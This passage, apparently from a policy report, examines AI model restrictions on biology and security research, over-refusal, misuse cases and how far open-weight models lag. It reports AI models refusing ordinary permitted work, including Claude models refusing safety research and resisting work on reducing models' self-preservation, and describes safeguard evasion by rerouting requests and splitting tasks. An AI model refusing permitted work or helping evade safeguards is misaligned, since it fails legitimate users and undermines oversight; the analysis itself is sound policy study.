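| Fable 5.1 (September) | Most professional research | 52.6% | 29.0% |
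| Fable 5.2 (November) | Most professional research | 74.6% | 29.0% |

By this measure, a biologist whose request went to Opus 5 in August lost nothing. By November, Opus 5 scored less than half as much as the model the biologist had chosen. The comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic ran the Fable models with safeguards on, which probably lowered some of their scores. But it suggests that a restriction can deprive scientists of more capability over time even if nobody tightens it.

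### A narrow trigger with a broad scope

Fable 5's block was a response to a biological hazard, not a restriction on general research ability, though it is easy to mistake for one because it covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic left physics and mathematics open, and didn't block them when its public model's score on the research test tripled.

Research skill still influenced the decision, because the models' progress in practical science was one of Anthropic's two reasons for blocking more than a short list of weapons questions. General ability can therefore help determine how much a restriction covers, even when a hazard triggers it.

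The case is good evidence that broad restrictions hinder scientists, but weaker evidence against a general trigger, which could lead to milder restrictions. Still, the August revision suggests that restrictions based on a general trigger would be harder to narrow. Anthropic could narrow its block by considering how close each kind of request came to helping with a weapon, but a company worried about research ability in general would have no obvious way to decide which requests to allow first.

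Outsiders also can't tell how many dangerous projects, if any, the block obstructed. The complaints are therefore evidence of its drawbacks, but there is little public evidence of its benefits to weigh against them.

### Who has complained

Biologists were frustrated with AI safeguards before Fable 5 existed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, interviewed experts up to April 1. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use," but doesn't give the number of interviewees or how many of them said this. The experts also said scientists mainly used language models to summarise literature and suggest better experimental questions. A classifier that reacts to biological subjects could easily interrupt such conversations.

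Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who uses AI for bioengineering, wrote of his work in May that "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, quotes him in its post *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. His remark predates Fable 5, so it can't be about the June block.

Behnam Neyshabur, an AI researcher and former principal scientist at Anthropic, made one of the sharpest criticisms after the launch. According to pharmaphorum, he imagined the model telling someone using AI against cancer, "Sorry, I can't help you." He was also objecting to the limits on AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company agreed the day after launch to make those limits visible. Biologists had to wait two months for Anthropic to narrow the block that affected them.

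Much of the remaining evidence is anecdotal. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes unnamed users whose sessions stopped mid-task, and a joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* contains a more serious report that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Few chemists or clinicians seem to have complained by name, although the original block covered chemistry and caught ordinary medical questions.

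Biologists have not organised a collective response comparable to the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which mathematicians led in June. *Biologists Should Articulate Their Position on AI* (2026), an opinion piece in Undark by a computational biologist, calls for something similar. The mathematicians' declaration was about preserving their field's values as AI takes on more of its work, so a biologists' version might not focus on access.

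### Refusals of harmless work

The best evidence of wrong refusals comes from the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark. Wintermute et al. (2026) adapted 61 routine tasks from published biology and wrote 46 fictional ones that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% (about four tasks) to 74% (about 45) on the routine tasks, and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Many of the combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as concealed hazards. Most refusals came from filters that the AI companies apply before the model starts to reason about the task.

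The filters may do better when the danger is obvious. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, and the most cautious one refused almost all of the dangerous questions. The two projects used different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that current safeguards are better at stopping someone who asks openly for dangerous help than at telling a disguised project from an ordinary one.

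Anthropic's main answer is that wrongly blocking a request is frustrating, while missing a dangerous one could contribute to a catastrophe. It also points out that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved any fallback. The rate for biologists could be much higher. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

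### Unpredictable blocks

Scientists can't plan around restrictions that seem to change from day to day, as they could with a rule that blocks all virology. Constantinides and Quick (2026) complain in *Asking open models about molecular biology* that Claude's safeguards are erratic. In the same week, an Opus model refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short genetic sequence of fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

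In September they asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in patients' samples, a step that makes microbial DNA easier to find. Opus 5 and all the open-weight models they tried answered, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. This was a single question, but Quick is an expert molecular biologist who wanted the answer for an ordinary purpose.

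Fable 5 redirects biology questions, but Opus 5 doesn't because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, according to its notice to users. A biologist who upgrades to a more capable model may therefore get less help, even if it isn't the most powerful one.

Some blocks are also hard to trace. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A paper that a scientist uploads could therefore trigger a switch to a fallback model, even if the scientist's own question was harmless.

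When Claude switches models, Anthropic's apps display a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching and edit the request instead. With these measures, scientists can see which model produced a result, but the measures don't help them predict whether the next request will get through.

### Company control over research topics

Anthropic decides which parts of biology count as dual-use, and scientists outside the company can't check all the evidence behind that decision. An anonymous biologist makes this objection in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June guest post in Cremieux's newsletter, which is sponsored by a company that serves AI developers. The biologist can't inspect the questions in Anthropic's biological hazard tests and doubts that a multiple-choice virology exam measures danger.

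The author therefore examined one of Anthropic's biology benchmarks that outsiders can apply to see, and reported several mistakes. One question asked which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes were from a mouse. The author admits not checking every problem thoroughly, and errors in a general biology test don't show that the hazard tests are bad. There is also a good reason to keep hazard tests secret, since the questions might help an attacker.

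The post also argues that slow experiments limit biology much more than a shortage of intelligence does. If that's true, a better model would add less to a weapons programme than Anthropic fears. But it would also add less to medicine, so blocking it would do less damage than the author suggests.

Anthropic responds that it consults outside experts and works with the US government on access for scientists. It hasn't named the experts who commented on the August rules. It also has a commercial interest in biology. According to NTI, it bought a drug-discovery start-up, Coefficient Bio. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's protein designers were already using the less restricted Mythos 5 to look for drug candidates. There is no evidence that competition motivated the block, which presumably cost Anthropic some sales. But an independent body would be better placed to decide which scientists can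 use the model.

### No clear appeal

A scientist whose legitimate work keeps triggering blocks can press "Send feedback." Anthropic says these reports help it improve the safeguards, but it doesn't promise on its help page to reply or to decide individual cases. By contrast, an American biologist whose proposed experiment looks risky under the new federal rules gets a recommendation from an independent panel.

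Developers such as Anthropic have verification programmes for life scientists, which are more useful than a feedback button for people who qualify. But these programmes give scientists access to a different version of the model, which isn't the same as having someone review a mistaken block.

Scientists can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for biology requests that its classifiers block before Fable writes anything, but not for most other requests blocked at that stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it applies the charge to biology because that category has one of the lowest rates of wrong blocks.

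### Scientists who support restrictions

Some scientists want tighter controls, though mostly narrow ones. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) addresses the biological data used to train AI models. Its framework would control certain infectious-disease datasets much like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

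Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. In the paper's abstract, that number refers to an appeal that followed a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, so fewer researchers may support the specific proposal. The proposal doesn't endorse anything like Fable 5's original block, and two of its authors, Bloomfield and Pannu, also favour narrowly targeted hazard tests.

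Experts disagree about how dangerous chatbots are. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* relays alarming results, but also quotes Gustavo Palacios, a Mount Sinai virologist who used to work in a Defense Department laboratory and who compares viruses to complex machines. The article notes that making a virus takes specialised equipment and practice as well as knowledge.

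Several experts NTI consulted thought the field had concentrated on testing models without first agreeing how much risk to accept. Without that agreement, a biologist and a safety team can reasonably disagree about whether a given refusal rate is too high.

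## Do restrictions slow defenders more than attackers?

A restriction that covers a whole field and exempts nobody could easily hurt defenders more than attackers. Most people who protect computer networks or develop vaccines obey the law and use tools their employers have approved, so they lose the help when an AI company blocks their request. An attacker can lie about the project, open a false account or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Defenders also greatly outnumber attackers. A broad restriction could leave the public less safe even if it stops some attacks.

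The opposite argument is that defenders have to stop every serious attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Halving the number of attempts lowers it to about 39%, and so does halving the defenders' failure rate. On these assumptions, a restriction is worthwhile if it reduces attempts by a larger factor than it raises the failure rate.

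### How the speed of defence changes the balance

Suppose attackers and defenders start work on the same day. Each side needs 30 days of research with the frontier model, or 60 days with the best model still available under a restriction. Attackers can strike as soon as they finish, but defenders need another 10 days to get a software fix to the public, or 300 days for a vaccine.

| Who can use the frontier model | Attack | Software fix | Vaccine |
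|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Day 30 | Day 40 (10 days late) | Day 330 (300 days late) |
| Nobody | Day 60 | Day 70 (10 days late) | Day 360 (300 days late) |
| Only defenders | Day 60 | Day 40 (20 days early) | Day 330 (270 days late) |
| Only attackers | Day 30 | Day 70 (40 days late) | Day 360 (330 days late) |

These numbers are invented, but they show that withholding a model from both sides may only delay the same outcome. For software, the result depends on whether defenders get an exemption and whether attackers evade the restriction.

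The vaccine is late in every row. Even if it took 100 days to reach people instead of 300, defenders with exclusive access would still be 70 days late. Preventing the attack therefore matters more in biology, and a restriction that stopped a group from ever finishing its weapon would help far more than a 30-day delay.

### Anthropic's misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the best public evidence about who tries to get around biological safeguards. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

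| Research | What the user hid | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Location, through a platform serving dozens of researchers | Blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Location and identity | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how poxviruses disable the immune system | Location, through a reseller | Let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
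| Designing drugs from animal venoms | Location | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning toxins | Location, and the toxins' identities in progress reports | Allowed most of the work |

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

The classifiers worked better than the rules about location. Anthropic banned the first platform's accounts in May, but its operator returned within days. The operator then rewrote the software to send biology requests to more permissive models and added a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit later documents from the virus project, which emphasised the functions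 the virus would lose rather than those it would gain.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with only old or small Claude models. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly saved the researcher clerical work. The restriction seems to have worked in this case, since the project continued with much less help than a stronger model could have given.

The classifier allowed the poxvirus application because that work focused on weakening a virus. It allowed most of the venom and toxin work because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from designing new molecules. Supporters of a general research trigger worry about people more like those experts than like novices.

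None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards may have kept the users in those cases away, but Fable 5 had only been available since the summer, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Openly malicious requests are easier to stop. In a separate case, Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian user building hacking tools. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Restrictions therefore stop careless attackers more reliably than skilled ones, who are probably more dangerous.

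### Telling attackers from researchers

Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release, described the cases more strongly than the company did. He called them chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published evidence doesn't establish this, since all five projects could have served medicine or public health.

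Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, even for harmless work. Asking for vague progress reports is more suspicious, though a scientist might do that to protect unpublished results.

Asking the scientists what their work is for might not help either, even if they answered honestly. Anthropic points out that most researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's real purpose.

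Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't separate the two groups from their requests alone, and that a company also needs to know who is asking and which institution they work for. It thinks trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities. The five cases support that conclusion for one company's model, but trusted access to Claude wouldn't have stopped the first platform from sending its customers' requests to a competitor.

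### What defenders lose

People who defend computers use much the same vocabulary as people who attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams protect live networks from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused, deflected or gave only vague advice in 12.2% of cases.

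The models failed most often on some of the most important work. They failed to help with 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but they helped with every request about reading activity logs.

Students who said their work was authorised had a higher failure rate (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. An attacker can also claim to be authorised, so a model shouldn't give the claim much weight, but these models seem to have failed honest users more often because they made it. A developer would have to verify authorisation outside the conversation.

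The study included no attackers, so it can't show that defenders fared worse than attackers. Its models are also old. But the problem hasn't disappeared. CyberScoop reports that some security professionals complained in 2026 that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work. Anthropic says that the bypass that led to the June export controls gave access only to routine defensive work, and that its safeguards block such work as a precaution.

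People who defend against disease have run into similar blocks. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session, even when the opening message was "Hello," according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. In *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, a researcher who works on a Lassa fever vaccine supports biosecurity measures but worries that they will burden some people more than others. Scientists in poorer countries who study local diseases may be among the worst affected.

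One explanation for such blocks, offered by LatchBio, is that safeguards tend to react to the wording of a request. They may therefore refuse a harmless task that contains a flagged word and miss a hazard hidden in a file describing a protein's structure. This favours attackers, who have a reason to disguise their work, over vaccine researchers, who usually name the pathogen.

These defenders could still use the fallback model, so on many tasks they probably lost little at first, though the gap has since grown.

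### Giving defenders access first

Differential access is a proposal to give defenders an advantage by deciding who gets an ability, and when. The idea was developed mainly for cybersecurity, and its proponents describe three levels:

- For low-risk abilities, the developer encourages as many defenders as possible to use them, including through open release.
- For medium-risk abilities, the developer checks who the users are and monitors what they do.
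- For the highest-risk abilities, the developer denies access by default and makes exceptions for a few carefully chosen defenders.

Defenders keep some access even at the strictest level, which requires exemptions to be in place when the restriction starts. If a company restricts a model immediately and creates exemptions two months later, defenders have no access in the meantime. Those two months match the "nobody" row of the table, or the "only attackers" row if someone evades the restriction.

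The defenders who most need help may also be the least able to use it safely. A small hospital is an attractive target for criminals, but it may not have the staff to protect an account that can run a powerful hacking model. A developer or government could instead run the model and send the hospital a list of weaknesses to fix.

OpenAI is trying a version of differential access in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces free access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-science model, for approved developers of defences against disease. It also extends access to some American and allied government partners. The early users have quite different plans:

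| Organisation | Planned use |
|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Checking orders for custom DNA |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Finding better candidates for medical countermeasures |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screening altered enzymes for treatments and studying emerging threats |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | Developing vaccines faster, including during an Ebola outbreak |

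The announcement contains no results, so it is evidence that OpenAI can find defenders to exempt but not that the exemptions have made anyone safer.

Fourth Eon's project addresses a weakness in DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order have long compared orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that this is increasingly insufficient. Bettelheim and Owens report warnings from other researchers that AI can design sequences that evade the screening software. Fourth Eon wants to judge a sequence by what it does, which could catch a dangerous design that isn't in any database.

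But better software protects people only if DNA companies use it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out that American rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every supplier. An attacker could look for a company that doesn't screen. Giving Fourth Eon a better model wouldn't close that gap, but a law requiring every supplier to screen could.

Cybersecurity has a similar bottleneck. A model can report a software flaw, but somebody still has to check the report and write a fix. Suppose a program's maintainers can fix 20 flaws a week and a model already finds 50. A model that found 500 would mostly lengthen the backlog, unless it also helped the maintainers check and fix them.

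Restrictions can still help despite a queue like this. If everyone could find flaws equally well, attackers could search for the ones that maintainers hadn't fixed yet. A restriction gives defenders a head start, but they benefit only if they finish the repairs before attackers get a similar model.

### Effects on AI safety research

AI safety researchers often have to provoke dangerous behaviour in AI systems to learn how to detect it, so their requests can look like misuse. They also need to understand how developers build models, so their requests are likely to trigger safeguards against AI research.

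Some refusals come from a model's training rather than a deployment restriction. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) asked four models to act as research assistants inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. They objected, for example, to making other models less inclined to preserve themselves, and they also said that humans should oversee changes to a model's training. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 rarely refused.

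The same thing happened twice in the researchers' own work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format some text because it described tests involving deception. It also refused to edit transcripts for an experiment until a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

A more recent paper, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), tested models from five companies on requests that might raise concerns about AI welfare. The researchers judged two of the experiments especially useful for safety, one on how models cheat under pressure and one on emotional instability. Only Kimi, a Chinese model, ever refused these, and it did so less than 1% of the time. When users said that a different experiment was not for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from about 16% to 51%. Models can therefore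 take a user's stated purpose into account, though an attacker can lie about it.

Fable 5's classifiers for AI research are meant to block people developing frontier language models, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the border between this work and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. For example, a researcher who trains a small model to deceive so they can test a lie detector has to do some of the same engineering as a company building a product.

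*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, said safeguards weren't yet hindering outside safety researchers, but some readers disagreed in the comments. One researcher called cybersecurity safeguards "a huge issue" for work on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. Another, who does strategic research at the think tank Forethought, said Fable blocked requests fairly often. Someone from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said Apollo had no access to Fable without the AI research classifiers. These are a few anecdotes, and access may have improved since.

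Safeguards also interfere with independent testing. A METR employee wrote in the same discussion that always working under Fable's safeguards would seriously hinder METR's measurement of AI research ability. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 at launch because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. A threshold for research ability would depend on such tests, so a restriction that keeps testers from measuring that ability would make the threshold harder to apply.

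Some testers do get exemptions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to it without the usual safeguards. But permission to test a model doesn't necessarily include permission to use it for other research. People in the discussion knew of programmes that relax cybersecurity safeguards, but not of any equivalent for AI research. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argues that Anthropic should have created one for academics and non-profit researchers before it imposed the block.

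A delay in access could become more harmful as AI improves. *Model access for third-parties* includes a forecast in which the best internal models make software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028, while models three months older make it about twice as fast, so a three-month delay would give insiders a 1.4-fold advantage over outsiders. By February 2029, the forecast speedups are 84 times and nine times, and the same delay would give insiders a ninefold advantage. The forecast is very speculative, and the author expects it to overstate the gap. But the danger it describes is specific to AI research, where blocking outsiders still lets the developer speed up while the people checking its work fall behind.

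### When each claim holds

Whether a restriction hurts attackers or defenders more depends mainly on four conditions.

| Condition | A restriction is more likely to help when | It is more likely to backfire when |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed of defence** | Defences take months or years to reach people | Defenders can fix a weakness within days |
| **Attackers' skill** | Attackers need a lot of help and ask for it openly | Attackers can disguise their work or do most of it themselves |
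| **Substitutes** | No other available model gives similar help | Attackers can switch to a similar model that defenders aren't allowed to use |
| **Exemptions** | Defenders have access from the first day | Defenders have to wait, or never qualify |

Biological attacks clearly meet the first condition for a helpful restriction. Cyberattacks meet it more often than one might expect, because even a quickly written fix doesn't protect people until they install it. Whether the other conditions are met varies from case to case. The bird flu researcher needed help but couldn't get it from a strong Claude model, while the operator of the first platform found a substitute.

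Exempting defenders would be especially hard under a restriction based on general research ability. A company worried about hacking can contact security firms and software maintainers before it launches a model. But the precautionary argument is about threats nobody has anticipated, so the company can't know which scientists will be the defenders. BioNTech, which helped develop one of the first COVID-19 vaccines, had previously worked mainly on cancer, so a company choosing biodefence organisations to exempt in 2019 might well have left it out.

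## Do restrictions achieve anything when open-weight models follow within months?

Restrictions can still achieve something, mainly by delaying wide access to a capability. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't take it back or block requests to it. On general tests, the best open-weight model is now about as good as the best public closed model was three months ago. The lag seems to be longer in hacking, and is probably longer in research too. A delay of a few months is useful mainly if somebody uses it to build defences.

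### The objection from marginal risk

Suppose 100 groups attempt a dangerous project. Ten would succeed using only web searches, 25 using the best open-weight model, and 30 using the best closed model. If the closed model's developer restricts it, the groups that lose access will switch to the open-weight model, and 25 will still succeed. The restriction therefore prevents five successes, even though the closed model would enable 20 more than web searches alone.

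Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, dividing what people achieve with a model by what they achieve without it. In an invented example, a closed model's ratio is 3 compared with web searches but only 1.2 compared with an open-weight model. Marginal risk depends on the smaller number, because people already have the open-weight model.

Critics argue that a company's restrictions stop few rule-breakers but burden everyone who follows the rules. If the open-weight model is nearly as good, though, most scientists can also switch to it, including many in poorer countries, so the restriction burdens them little. The objection is strongest for people who can use only approved tools.

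The first full statement of how to judge marginal risk came from Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much an open-weight release adds to the misuse that closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their analysis:

1. Specify the threat.
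2. Work out how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Present evidence of the extra risk from releasing the model.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues thought researchers disagreed so much about open models partly because their studies covered different steps in assessing the risk. They found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, but expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

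The approach has since entered official American guidance, according to Musheno's CSIS analysis, but it is hard to apply. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that when testers try to provoke harmful answers from a model, they rarely check what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools. Without that comparison, nobody knows the marginal risk, and a lack of evidence for it doesn't show that it is small. The marginal risk also varies by user. Musheno points out that a laboratory with staff and equipment may lack only one thing that a model can supply, while a novice lacks nearly everything.

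A deeper problem is that marginal risk depends on what other developers do. Suppose two companies sell equally good closed models. If only one restricts its model, the 100 groups switch to the other company's and 30 still succeed, so each company can truthfully say that restricting its own model would achieve nothing. If both restrict, five fewer groups succeed. The baseline also rises with every release, as it does for relative thresholds. Marginal risk is therefore a good guide to what one company can achieve today, but a poor one when governments or companies could act together.

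### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest estimate, comparing models on an index of general ability. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

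The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has appeared. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can finish. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but it based this estimate on METR's data.

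In hacking, the lag seems to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated 32-step attack. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

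The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a mid-2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions developers couldn't easily see. This is probably because makers of open-weight models train more heavily on public tests, deliberately or not. But companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which could exaggerate the lag on private tests.

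| Estimate (2026) | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General ability | 3 (6 for the best American model) |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry, October | Hacking | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, mid-2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, mid-2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |

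It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed on AISI's hacking tests, which had shown a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But the 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap had widened since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

### Whether general scores reflect research ability

A three-month gap in general scores doesn't necessarily mean a three-month gap in research ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, for three models that would look interchangeable to a user who saw only those scores. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback, scored 90.9%, and Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, scored 92.9%.

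The three models were much further apart on a non-public test in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The science questions were probably too easy to separate the models. Rewriting a program requires a model to plan a long piece of work and fix its own mistakes, although it isn't scientific research.

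Developers' choice of tests can make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. DeepSeek's results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind, but CAISI estimated a lag of about eight months using tests it had chosen in advance. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models also tend to be more reliable and useful than open-weight models with similar scores, in ways that benchmarks don't capture well.

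Research involves many unfamiliar problems, so open-weight models' lag in research ability is probably closer to their lag on private tests than to Raschka's three months. This is an educated guess, because most of these tests cover programming, mathematics, hacking or exam questions rather than research.

The September comparison by Constantinides and Quick, in which Opus 5.5 refused a laboratory question, is evidence for the opposite conclusion. All the models had tools for finding and reading papers, and Quick graded the answers.

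| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | 70% | No such setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |

The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At the same setting, none of the four open-weight models did better than Opus 5, and three did slightly worse. They reached 85% only at a setting that Constantinides and Quick didn't try with Claude. They were cheaper, though. DeepSeek's best answer cost five cents and took three and a half minutes, while Opus 5's cost $2.15 and took seven minutes.

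This comparison used one question and one judge, and Constantinides and Quick don't say whether Quick knew which model had written each answer. The task was to find, assess and combine published results, which is only part of research. All the models got their facts right, and the grades mostly reflected how well the models noticed problems in the papers they read.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the frontier, because Opus 5 wasn't Anthropic's best model. But Opus 5 was Fable's fallback for biology, so the comparison is fair for a biologist choosing between that fallback and an open-weight model. The open-weight models were good substitutes for that biologist on that question, and presumably would have been equally good for someone who intended harm.

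### What a delay is worth

The main reply to the objection is that even a short delay can be valuable. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The value of that time depends on how long the defence takes. The earlier example of a software fix and a vaccine shows this if we change it so that attackers can't do the work without a model as good as the frontier one. They have to wait months, counted here as 30 days each, for an open-weight model to catch up, and then need another 30 days. Defenders have the restricted model from the first day, so the fix reaches the public on day 40 and the vaccine on day 330.

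| Lag | Attack | Software fix | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | 10 days late | 300 days late |
| 3 months | Day 120 | 80 days early | 210 days late |
| 6 months | Day 210 | 170 days early | 120 days late |
| 12 months | Day 390 | 350 days early | 60 days early |

For software, a three-month lag is enough, and any extra time helps people who are slow to install the fix. For the vaccine, only the 12-month lag protects people in time, but each extra month of lag up to that point shortens the period without protection by 30 days. If defenders aren't exempt from the restrictions, they have to wait for the same open-weight model as the attackers, so a longer lag gives them no advantage.

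These figures describe a single ability. A company that restricts only one model delays attackers once, but a company that restricts each new model while it leads keeps them permanently behind. The gap also matters more if progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a six-month gap is a threefold difference. At double that pace, the same gap is a ninefold difference.

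A company can keep a standing gap and still eventually lift restrictions on its old models. Amazon published Ergo's parameters on December 1, about six months after Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. If Ergo is as close to Fable 5 in biology as it is on general tests, Fable 5's remaining biology block now achieves very little, and Anthropic could lift it without helping attackers much. Someone would have to test Ergo's biology skills first, since similar general scores don't guarantee similar skill in biology.

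There has been one rough test of whether a delay helps. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the open-weight GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold roughly five months later. In early autumn, Lambert saw little sign of harm from GLM-5.3 and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April.

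By October 30, after a series of serious software flaws came to light, Lambert was less comfortable with the word "fine" but still largely stood by the argument. He expected an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert notes that finding such a flaw is only one step in an attack.

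It is hard to tell from this whether the five months mattered. If GLM-5.3 has done less damage than people feared, the danger may have been smaller than they thought, or defenders may have used Mythos Preview to fix the worst flaws first, or both.

A delay is probably less useful when the restriction is based on general research ability. Defenders given a model that is good at hacking know to look for software flaws, but defenders against an unidentified threat wouldn't know what to prepare for. They could work on general measures, such as better DNA screening, or use the restricted model to look for new threats. Both would help, but neither is as quick as fixing a known flaw.

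### Safeguards for open-weight models

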